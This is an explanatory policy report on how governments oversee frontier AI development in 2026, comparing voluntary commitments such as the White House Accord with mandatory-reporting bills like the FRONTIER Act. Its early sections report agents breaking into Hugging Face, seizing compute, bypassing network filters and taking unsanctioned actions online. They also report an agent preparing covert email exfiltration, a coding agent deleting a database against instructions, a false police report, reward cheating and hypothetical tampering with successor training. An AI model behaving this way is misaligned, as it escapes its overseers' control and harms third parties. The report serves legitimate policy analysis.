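# How Governments Oversee High-Risk AI Development: What Leaders Need to Know and When They Can Intervene

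## What governments are trying to oversee

Government oversight of high-risk AI development is the set of laws, agreements and institutions through which political leaders and their officials learn what AI developers are building, judge whether it is safe, and intervene when they think it is not. Most of this development happens inside a few frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. A high-risk AI development programme is any work, by a company or a state, to build or train an AI system that could plausibly cause a catastrophe. The catastrophe could result from misuse, such as someone using a model to attack a power grid, or from loss of control, where a system acts outside what its operators intend and they cannot reliably stop or correct it.

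### The stages of a programme

A programme typically moves through planning, training, testing, internal use, limited release and general release. The stages overlap, and a model already on sale may go back into training.

During planning, the company decides how large a model to train and obtains the compute, meaning the specialised chips and data centres needed for training. No new system exists yet that could be misused or escape. But once the company has paid for the chips, it has strong financial reasons to use them.

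Developers first train a model to predict vast amounts of text and other data, then shape its conduct, largely through reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. The behaviour that scores highly can differ from what the developer wanted. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argues that current methods produce models that increasingly cheat for high scores, and that penalties for cheating sometimes teach them to cheat more cleverly. Paul Christiano led safety work at the US government's AI testing centre from 2024 to 2026 and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Developers also train models as agents, which carry out long tasks on their own with tools and network access, so a model can act on real computers before training ends.

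Evaluations are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. Testers often remove safeguards to see a model's full abilities, which makes the test itself hazardous. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported in August that agents had taken unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs of a cyber evaluation, according to Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, and the models ran without their developers' cyber safeguards. In July, agents being tested at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

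Internal use means a developer using a model inside the company, often before release and often for its own AI research. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) collects the companies' own figures. In August 2026, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time, and it rated its model Claude as leading 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. By November, OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 days of agent work for each day of human work.

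Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, call this delegation "handoff". They fear that an agent with goals its developer never intended could pass those goals on to the next model by tampering with its training or tests. This is a hypothesis, and they say people still set the broad direction of research and make the consequential go/no-go decisions. But such tampering could happen without any model being released, and customers would not see it.

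A limited release gives a model to trusted partner organisations before the public, so more people could misuse or steal it. General release opens the model to almost anyone, and misuse becomes the more immediate worry. Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, reports that investigators from the Government Accountability Office, the audit body of the US Congress, posed as attackers and got four leading chatbots to produce workable plans for a bombing and for an attack on the power grid, each in under 12 hours.

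Loss of control can therefore arise at any point from training onward. The conditions that favour it (the newest model, few safeguards, long tasks without supervision) tend to coincide before release. US agencies recognise this in their October 2026 guidance on incidents. One of the agencies said the guidance is for organisations that train and test agents, "particularly pre-deployment, cutting edge SI agents with reduced safeguards" (The Vanguard USA, *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*). On 29 September, President Trump had ordered the executive branch to use "SI", for super intelligence, in place of "AI" (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders*, 2026). A rule that takes effect only at public release would not cover loss of control that happens earlier.

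### Degrees of loss of control

More capable AI models will make fewer ordinary errors, such as a chatbot getting a date wrong, but extra capability can make matters worse when a system works steadily towards a goal its user does not share. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts, drew this contrast in a September brief quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*. By the panel's definition, people have lost control when they can no longer count on being able to steer an autonomous AI system, limit what it does or shut it down, according to the UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026).

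Other definitions set different thresholds. The EU's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI covers any loss of the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* counted only cases with no clear path to regaining control. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a coding agent that wiped a company's production database against explicit instructions. That incident meets the EU's definition but not the report's. A minister who hears "loss of control" in a briefing should ask which definition the speaker means.

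The October US guidance uses a more operational term, "SI control incident". According to the National Law Review, this occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that breach the limits their operator set. A near-miss is an event that stopped short of this but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. If a hacker tricks an agent into stealing data, the agencies treat the theft as instructed, so it is mainly a cybersecurity case.

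Neither term indicates how bad an incident is. Stix and colleagues tried to rank incidents by reading 130 works, finding 40 scenarios of loss of control, and keeping the 12 that were concrete enough to assess. They rated these by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to halt the harm), and defined three degrees: deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control. Adding the American near-miss below deviation makes a four-grade scale.

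| Grade | What happens | Seen by early December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Near-miss | An agent comes close to breaching its operator's limits | Yes |
| Deviation | An agent breaches the limits; the harm is small and fairly easy to contain | Yes, repeatedly |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage; people can contain it, but with difficulty and perhaps at great cost | Disputed |
| Strict loss of control | The harm is as severe as can be, and permanent | No |

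OpenAI disclosed a clear near-miss on 18 November. One of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient but never ran them, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. The British test in the summer was a deviation. UK AISI ended the runs within an hour of detecting unusual data transfers and found no resulting harm outside the test.

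The dispute is mostly about the July breach. Pistillo and colleagues count the year's incidents as the first real-world cases of bounded loss of control. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, also speaks of significant loss of control, and points out that the agents broke into Hugging Face and took over a large part of OpenAI's own computing infrastructure. Yet all four people who wrote the *Playbook* also worked on *Handoff*, which in 2025 drew the line between deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion of economic damage, a figure taken from a 2011 US government assessment of national-level events and adjusted for inflation. Public accounts of the July breach describe intrusion and seized computing capacity, but no loss of that size. Pistillo and colleagues can answer that their definition covers events that could do such damage, whether or not they did.

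The dollar threshold is rough. The same 2011 assessment set it at $100 million for earthquakes and floods. Stix and colleagues also used a single cost estimate to measure both severity and persistence, so an agent that defeated every attempt to stop it but did very little damage would score low. The Eurasia Review article offers a better test for such a case, though the test was meant for defence systems. The test is whether the people responsible could prevent, interrupt or contain the action in the time available. OpenAI detected suspicious activity inside its systems on 19 July, six days after the intrusion into Hugging Face ended. By that test, control failed in July regardless of how much the damage cost.

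Nobody in this debate claims that the top grade has occurred. Christiano describes it as an AI takeover, in which AI systems decide what happens on Earth and a president who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as one civilian against the US military. People might survive a takeover, so extinction, the example Stix and colleagues give, is too narrow a marker for the top grade. According to the summary published with Christiano's lectures, the July agents followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt, except that they did not see people as obstacles to overcome and did not aim to take over fully.

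Researchers have not settled whether the lower grades lead to the higher ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found too little evidence to tell whether today's capabilities and tendencies would grow into loss of control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) graded 19 studies of properties such as strategic deception and autonomous replication, and judged loss of control "weakly plausible". The review covered models only up to mid-2025, and its most common criticism of the studies was that artificial experiments may not predict behaviour in the real world. The July breach partly addresses this criticism because it happened on real systems, but it is evidence only about the lower half of the scale.

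The review also left out passive loss of control, in which people delegate so many decisions to AI systems that they can no longer follow them, without any system resisting a shutdown. Handoff inside a company could end this way, and there might be no incident to report.

### What reaches the leader

A president or minister learns of all this third-hand, and even the developer sees only part of it. On Anthropic's most-used internal platform, monitoring software flags about 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, and staff read about 50. Pistillo and colleagues estimate from the company's disclosures that the weekly total is 50 to 100 million transcripts, so staff read at most one in a million. Other AI systems check the rest.

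Officials know less than developers do. Companies choose what to disclose about handoff, when to disclose it, and which measure to use. The reports they publish with a new model describe the model, not how the company runs its research. Outside inspection has not fixed this. In what Pistillo and colleagues call the most extensive independent assessment to date, readers found most of the decisive evidence redacted, and a planned check on how much compute went to safety was removed from the scope midway.

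Developers also have reasons to slant what they report. Bad news can delay a release, bring a lawsuit or help a rival. General warnings do a developer fairly little harm. Kornbluh notes that Anthropic told investors it "may deploy models whose behavior we cannot adequately verify" and still went public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Developers are slower to disclose specific incidents. Anthropic waited more than two months to tell Philadelphia police that one of its models had sent them an invented murder report, according to TRT Haber's *Anthropic'in yapay zekası sahte cinayet ihbarında bulundu*. Developers can also overstate a model's dangers, because calling it dangerously capable promotes its abilities.

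There is less public evidence about how information passes from officials to ministers, and the case for a gap there rests on incentives. Officials who test models with the companies' consent risk losing access if they raise a false alarm. Their superiors may also not welcome an alarm. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that President Trump has bristled at anything that could hinder the industry, and the American testing centre belongs to a department whose job is to promote business. Officials who want a bigger budget or new powers may instead be tempted to overstate the risks. Even an honest summary can mislead. Uuk and colleagues stress that "weakly plausible" describes the quality of the evidence and does not mean that the risk is unlikely, but a one-page brief could easily leave out that distinction.

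These gaps matter more when AI systems fail quickly. Participants in a US government workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than human responders can react, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, its monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but OpenAI took another two and a half hours to end the run. If a minister has to decide whether to intervene, the response will start even later.

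### The bodies involved

- The Super Intelligence Force is the US interagency task force on AI that President Trump announced on 4 October 2026; Crowell & Moring note that four senior officials lead it, among them the Director of National Intelligence, and that it has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities.
- CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is the US government's AI testing centre; it was the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025 and then CAISI until autumn 2026.
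- The Commerce Department houses CAISSI, and its secretary would gain emergency powers over AI developers under the FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress.
- The National Security Agency (NSA) is the US signals intelligence agency, and its Super Intelligence Security Center helped to write the October guidance.
- UK AISI is the British government body that tests frontier models.
- The EU's AI Office receives safety reports on models from the companies that signed the Code of Practice.

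There are four positions on what such bodies should do. The Trump administration and the six companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September rely on voluntary commitments, which the president calls self-policing. Others want mandatory reporting and a narrow legal power to stop a programme in an emergency. Some would go further, with government licences, a state-run project or an outright ban. A fourth group fears what a president might do with such powers and wants to limit the executive. The four groups disagree on five questions: whether the right information reaches leaders in time, how much tests can show about loss of control, what powers exist to stop a programme and whether they work, how to weigh promised benefits against catastrophe, and which part of government should be responsible for oversight.

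## The case for voluntary commitments

The Trump administration and the six companies that signed the Accord hold that each developer is responsible for the safety of its own models, and that government should catch people who break the law with AI rather than approve models in advance. President Trump said on 29 September that "there should be tremendous self-regulation" (Gold and Talcott, *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact*, 2026).

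David Sacks has argued for this position at the greatest length. He was the White House's "AI czar" until March 2026, and in September CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026) still described him as a top Trump adviser on AI.

### Why supporters prefer self-policing

Sacks mainly objects to requiring government approval before a model's release. On a podcast in August, he called this a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He said that new models would have to wait in line for testing, and that the agencies that approve drugs and aircraft take years to review new products. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), an admiring piece on a partisan site, quotes him at length. Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* reports that in June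 he put the American lead over China at six to nine months. A slow approval process could use up all of that lead.

Reviewing an AI model need not take as long as approving a drug. The White House's draft order from May allowed up to 90 days of government access. That is still a third to a half of the lead Sacks described, though a company could keep building its next model while it waited. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, agrees in *An open letter to David Sacks* that China is closing the gap but denies that American regulation is the cause.

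Sacks also warns of regulatory capture, in which firms shape their regulator's rules in their own favour. He says Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind are behind a proposal for a body like FINRA, through which American stockbrokers police themselves. He thinks the new body would really be a government regulator, and that big companies could afford its approvals more easily than start-ups. But the Accord is open to a similar complaint, because it lets six of the largest companies write the standards.

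President Trump argues that it is hard to find people with the skill to examine AI models. "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models," he told reporters, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. House Speaker Mike Johnson added that technological change had made Congress's earlier AI proposals obsolete. Developers do know their models better than officials do. But the Accord asks outside auditors to check the companies' safeguards, and those auditors would face much the same problem. The government also tests models itself, through CAISSI and the NSA.

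Another argument is that companies are more candid when reporting an incident cannot bring a fine or a shutdown. The events of 2026 give this some support. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their agents had hacked into other companies, and OpenAI also disclosed its November near-miss. But Anthropic's delay in warning Philadelphia police shows that a voluntary system does not guarantee prompt disclosure. Companies that disclose incidents can also be sued, even if no regulator is involved. OpenAI now faces a class action over the Hugging Face breach, Duball reports.

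Finally, supporters argue that developers have their own reasons to avoid disaster. On 12 September, Amodei called for the industry to pace its development of the most capable models. Sacks replied the next day that companies could slow down without anyone's permission, and that liability and customers already pushed them to be careful, according to Bolt (2026), in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*. Sacks prefers product liability, under which a maker pays for the harm its product does, to an approval regime. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, notes that the European Union has already chosen strict product liability, with rules that start on 9 December.

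Liability works best when a court can trace the harm and the company can pay for it. Neither is certain with high-risk AI. In its share prospectus, Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and said it was unclear which laws would apply to harm from chatbots. No company could pay for a catastrophe. Lawsuits also discourage disclosure much as fines do, so liability conflicts with the argument about candour.

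Commercial incentives can also lead companies to rush. Duball cites a New York Times report, based on company emails, that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about security months before the Hugging Face breach and that its executives had called for faster testing. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, argues that the American people bear the consequences of such decisions.

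The case for voluntary commitments is more persuasive if the danger is small. In June Sacks said there was "very little evidence" of an imminent catastrophe, though he accepted that Anthropic's Mythos model was "at the level of a cyber weapon" and said he was open to evidence. The Hugging Face breach came a month later, but in September he still told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic".

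### The order of 2 June 2026

On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump revoked his predecessor's AI order, which had placed requirements on developers. Seventeen months later he signed his own AI order, which relies on voluntary cooperation, although PPC Land (2026) describes the change as a full circle.

The White House nearly issued the executive order in May. It had invited AI executives to the Oval Office for the signing, then cancelled after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sacks lobbied against the draft overnight, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). Sacks reportedly called the draft "just something doomers wanted". Trump said publicly that he did not want a regulatory "blocker" in the way of the American lead over China. He signed a nearly identical text on 2 June, without a public ceremony.

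Under the order, the NSA uses a classified test of cyber capabilities to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then choose to give the government access to such a model up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners, down from 90 days in the May draft.

Some officials had earlier compared the planned framework to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines. But the order states that nothing in it shall "authorize the creation of a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Lennett notes that the May draft also ruled out licensing, so the lobbyists did not win that clause in the days between the two versions.

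The clause restricts what agencies can do under this one order. Congress could still pass a licensing law, and a later president could revoke the order, as Trump revoked Biden's. The administration has also used other powers against developers. According to Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026), the Commerce Department issued a national-security directive on 12 June barring foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models, and the company blocked everyone because it could not check its users' citizenship.

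Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the June order. Senator Bernie Sanders said it "does almost nothing to protect Americans". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the order's voluntary character a "continuing fiction" and argued that open-ended orders give officials more ways to control how companies develop and use AI.

### What the Accord commits companies to

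The Accord is a single page, and its formal title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Trump signed it alongside Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* reproduces most of the text, which sets out four layers of controls and audits:

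1. Each company puts in place internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment. The controls cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should ensure that models do not hack or access technical systems "in unintended ways".
2. An internal team makes sure that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
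3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same thing from outside.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and oversees the repairs.

The first layer covers training as well as deployment, so the Accord applies before a model's release, when loss of control can already happen. This is a strength because the June order deals only with access to models and tests only their cyber capabilities. Zuckerberg wrote that the commitments "should give people more confidence", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). He also told reporters that the Accord was a start and not the only thing the companies would do.

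But no layer reports to the government. The auditor's findings go to a committee of the company's board, and the text does not require companies to tell officials about an incident, a failed audit or a dangerous new capability. A president who relied on the Accord alone would learn of these things only if a company chose to share them. The signed text also sets no penalty for breaking a commitment, although Johnson spoke of "consequences" for companies that fall short. Trump called the Accord "morally binding". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements.

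The auditor's task is also narrow, because it is to check whether controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. A firm with weak controls that worked as designed could pass. Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that the Accord names no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, and leaves the companies to agree on standards among themselves.

Technology auditors have objected too. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors. *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a Federal News Network commentary by another auditor, argues that a credible market protects careful auditors from competitors who undercut them with poor work. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assessments, so she stands to gain from stricter rules, but her worry is reasonable when each company picks and pays its own auditor. According to Crowell & Moring,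 California passed laws in October that create a process for validating AI auditors, which could help.

The Accord also does not specify when a company should stop, and it sets no thresholds for what a model can do. The companies' own policies went further on this point. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, counted twelve companies with published policies, including all six that later signed the Accord. METR had found in 2024 that every policy it studied used capability thresholds, such as the point at which a model could help someone develop a biological weapon, and that the policies committed companies to check whether their models were getting close.

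The accord's reach is also limited. Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos and Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft and Amazon are both on METR's list, so they have their own safety policies.

President Biden already obtained voluntary safety commitments from a similar group of companies in July and September 2023. By the end of 2024, some had publicly shown that they were keeping most of their promises, while others had given very little public evidence of doing so.

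### The December milestones

The Accord had no dates until 3 December, when officials from the Super Intelligence Force met the six signatories and agreed on a timetable. The White House list of companies names SpaceX instead of xAI, Musk's AI company. CNA (2026) quotes the White House statement. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) adds the item on roadmaps and points out several of the gaps.

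| Due | What the companies agreed to do | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor | When the auditor must finish an audit |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for internal controls that monitor alignment in "critical areas" | What the critical areas are |
| 31 December 2026 | Produce roadmaps for cybersecurity and biosecurity risks | What a roadmap must contain |
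| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | When the controls must be fully working |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | Whether anyone outside the company sees the result |

Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's judgement that the meeting "adds heft to the agreement". It gives officials something to check, since by the new year they can ask each company to name its auditor. But the order of the steps is odd, because companies must hire auditors a month before they have to set minimum standards for the controls those auditors will assess. Faisal notes that a company faces no clear penalty for missing a date.

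### Whether developers stop by themselves

Supporters of voluntary oversight can point to several occasions in 2026 when developers halted their own work.

On 18 August OpenAI announced that, after the Hugging Face breach, it had paused some of the reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for deployment for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). On 31 August Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Training environments are the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks during reinforcement learning.

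OpenAI paused work again in September, after an agent in a training run got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot on the 20th. It stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool-using work with its most capable models (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). An AP report linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within the scope it had been given in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

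The shelved release is the best evidence in the case for voluntary commitments. OpenAI gave up a launch because of its own test results, and no law required it to. The training pauses are weaker evidence, since they came after agents had breached their limits. In each case the company chose how much to stop and when to start again. A company that shelves a public release can also keep using the model internally, where the risk of losing control may be greatest.

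It is also hard to know how companies would behave without the threat of rules. Crowell & Moring describe regulators, congressional committees, state attorneys general and private plaintiffs all investigating developers more aggressively. Before the midterm elections, senators from both parties were negotiating a bill that would let the government block unsafe models. That pressure gives companies a reason to show restraint, so the pauses may partly result from the mandatory rules that Sacks opposes.

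Companies can change their voluntary commitments. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for handling dangerous capabilities, once included a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) and Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026).

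Anthropic replies that if a careful company stops alone, less careful rivals will set the pace, which could make the world less safe. The company still paused some training six months later, so dropping the pledge did not mean it would never stop. But pausing some training environments for several weeks is a much smaller sacrifice than halting development while a rival catches up, which is the situation the old pledge was meant for.

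If Anthropic is right, good intentions alone cannot make voluntary commitments work, because each company's restraint depends on what its rivals do. Companies could agree to slow down together, but that carries legal risk. Plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development, and Crowell & Moring warns that the regular meetings planned under the Accord may raise similar concerns.

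## The case for mandatory reporting with a narrow power to stop

Supporters of mandatory reporting want a law requiring every large developer to tell the government about serious incidents and dangerous models, because a company's promise binds only that company. They also want the government to be able to halt a model, but only when officials can show that a catastrophe is close. Unlike under licensing, developers would not need permission to train or release a model.

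Anthropic is the best-known company that supports this approach. Quartz (2026) reported that Amodei, in a June essay, compared AI to cars, aircraft and medicines, which already face binding safety rules, and wrote that it was time for "more serious and binding regulation of AI". Three Republicans and three Democrats in the House of Representatives have sponsored the FRONTIER Act. Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, called it "the best proposal (so far)", according to *ICYMI*, a press release from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the sponsors.

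The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a think tank, is more guarded. It called the June discussion draft that led to the FRONTIER Act the best attempt so far at a federal framework, but said Congress should not pass that draft without narrower limits on state laws and somewhat stronger federal powers.

The argument for mandatory reporting is mostly that developers shouldn't be able to keep serious incidents secret. When the sponsors introduced the bill in July, Representative Erin Houchin pointed out that an advanced system had just broken out of its developer's testing environment. She said such an incident "shouldn't stay behind closed doors", according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. The argument for a narrow stopping power is about how the government uses its authority. Just after the June directive against Anthropic's newest models, LawAI agreed that such models pose national security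 risks, but wanted the government to deal with them in a transparent and legally sound way.

### Anthropic's draft bill

Politico reported on 16 October that Anthropic had shown members of Congress its own draft bill, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The draft is private, so the public knows its terms from Politico's sources and summaries such as Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

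The draft puts into legal form a framework that Anthropic published in June, which applies only to developers of very large models with more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion. Covered companies would have to test their models for serious risks, publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers and report major safety incidents to the Commerce Department.

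Outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review each developer and its models. Developers could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. These evaluators would have to alert the government to the worst dangers, whereas auditors under the Accord report to a committee of the company's board.

An evaluator who found an "imminent enumerated risk" would have to tell Commerce within 72 hours of completing the assessment. Because the 72 hours would not start until then, a long assessment could delay the warning by weeks.

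The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of causing over $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring over 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. The reported list does not include chemical or nuclear weapons.

Commerce would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to halt a model. The draft prohibits every other federal department, agency and officer from suspending a model's development, deployment or internal use.

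### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act is separate from the AI Incident Reporting Act, though the two House bills are sometimes confused. Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act dates from 25 June, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). It would give developers seven days to report dangerous activity and require Commerce to pass the most serious incidents to congressional leaders within 48 hours. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July as H.R. 9925, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows its referral to two House committees.

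The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has three tiers of duties. Any company that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations must publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents. A developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also publish a safety framework, hire an annual auditor and register with the Commerce Department. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending must also retain an independent verification organisation, an evaluator that Commerce licenses. The Canary Institute's essay *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* estimates that about five companies are in the top tier.

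Developers would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident after learning enough to believe that one had happened. If an incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they would have to tell law enforcement within 24 hours. Four kinds of event count:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model
- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm
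- a developer loses control of a model
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe

Only the second requires harm. The bill does not define loss of control, but the Canary essay interprets it as covering any escape from a test environment. Under that interpretation, the July breach would have required a report. OpenAI's November near-miss might not have required one, because the agent never ran its scripts.

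The commerce secretary could stop a model without a judge's permission. The secretary could issue a provisional order after preliminarily determining that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The order would take effect as soon as the developer received it and last up to 45 days. The developer would normally get a warning and a chance to fix the problem first, but the secretary could skip both if the danger was too immediate. A final order would need a written finding and last up to 90 days. The secretary could renew it only after a new finding.

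An order could cover development and internal use as well as release. By default, it would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained substantially on its outputs. This matters for handoff because a developer could not get around the order by having the halted model train a successor.

The Canary essay supports the bill but identifies several gaps. Only evaluators of top-tier companies must refer an imminent danger to the secretary, and the secretary need not act on a referral. The bill has no whistleblower protection, unlike Anthropic's draft. The essay also objects that Commerce would have no investigators and no power to demand documents. This is true for smaller developers but slightly overstated for top-tier companies, because Commerce could order a new assessment of them after an incident and see the evidence behind it.

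### The Senate's duty of care

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have negotiated a different approach. Their bill would create a duty of care, requiring developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court. The senators also debated letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026).

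A duty of care applies all the time, so a developer could break it even when there is no emergency. It is also vague, so companies would not know exactly what it required until Commerce or the courts had decided some cases. The negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts.

Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar had been close to proposing a bill, but disagreements with Anthropic put the deal on hold, according to Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*, which cites Punchbowl. Anthropic wanted companies to be required to disclose their systems' risks publicly and objected to giving the Commerce Department an ongoing injunction power.

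| | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Senate draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger for stopping a model | Foreseeable, imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage or over 50 deaths or serious injuries, from three listed causes | Present or impending risk of harm on the same scale, from a longer list of causes | Government judges the model unsafe; threshold unknown |
| Who decides | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | The commerce secretary; courts review final orders | The government, subject to challenge in federal court |
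| Deadline | Evaluators report imminent risk within 72 hours of finishing an assessment | 72 hours for incidents and for evaluators' referrals; 24 hours if lives are at risk | None reported |
| Penalty | June framework: fines linked to global revenue, rising with repeat violations | Up to $1 million a day for reporting failures; up to $10 million a day for defying an order, and prison for wilful violations | None reported |
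| State laws | Overrides some | Overrides state rules on risk transparency, audits and incident reports | Overrides some |
| Status in December 2026 | Private draft | In committee; sponsors are rewriting it | No published text when Reuters reported its terms in September |

None of the three is law. The FRONTIER Act will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January unless both chambers pass it, so its sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that they seem eager to use them. The new majority may be more willing to regulate developers, but President Trump could still veto a bill.

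### Whether the trigger fits the incidents of 2026

Baker Botts notes that no incident disclosed so far has caused $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. But both triggers depend on the risk of such harm, so officials could act before it occurred.

The July breach is the strongest candidate for a stop order. Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce would have had to persuade a judge that $1 billion in damage was foreseeable and imminent. But the intrusion into Hugging Face was over before OpenAI detected it, so the case would have depended on the chance of a repeat, and a judge might well have refused. The UK test in the summer and the invented murder report fell far short of the threshold.

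The House bill might have reached further. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of mass harm. Read literally, this covers a risk that exists now, even if the disaster is months away. Commerce could then have argued that any model able and inclined to break into other companies met the test, though a court might reject so broad a reading of "imminent".

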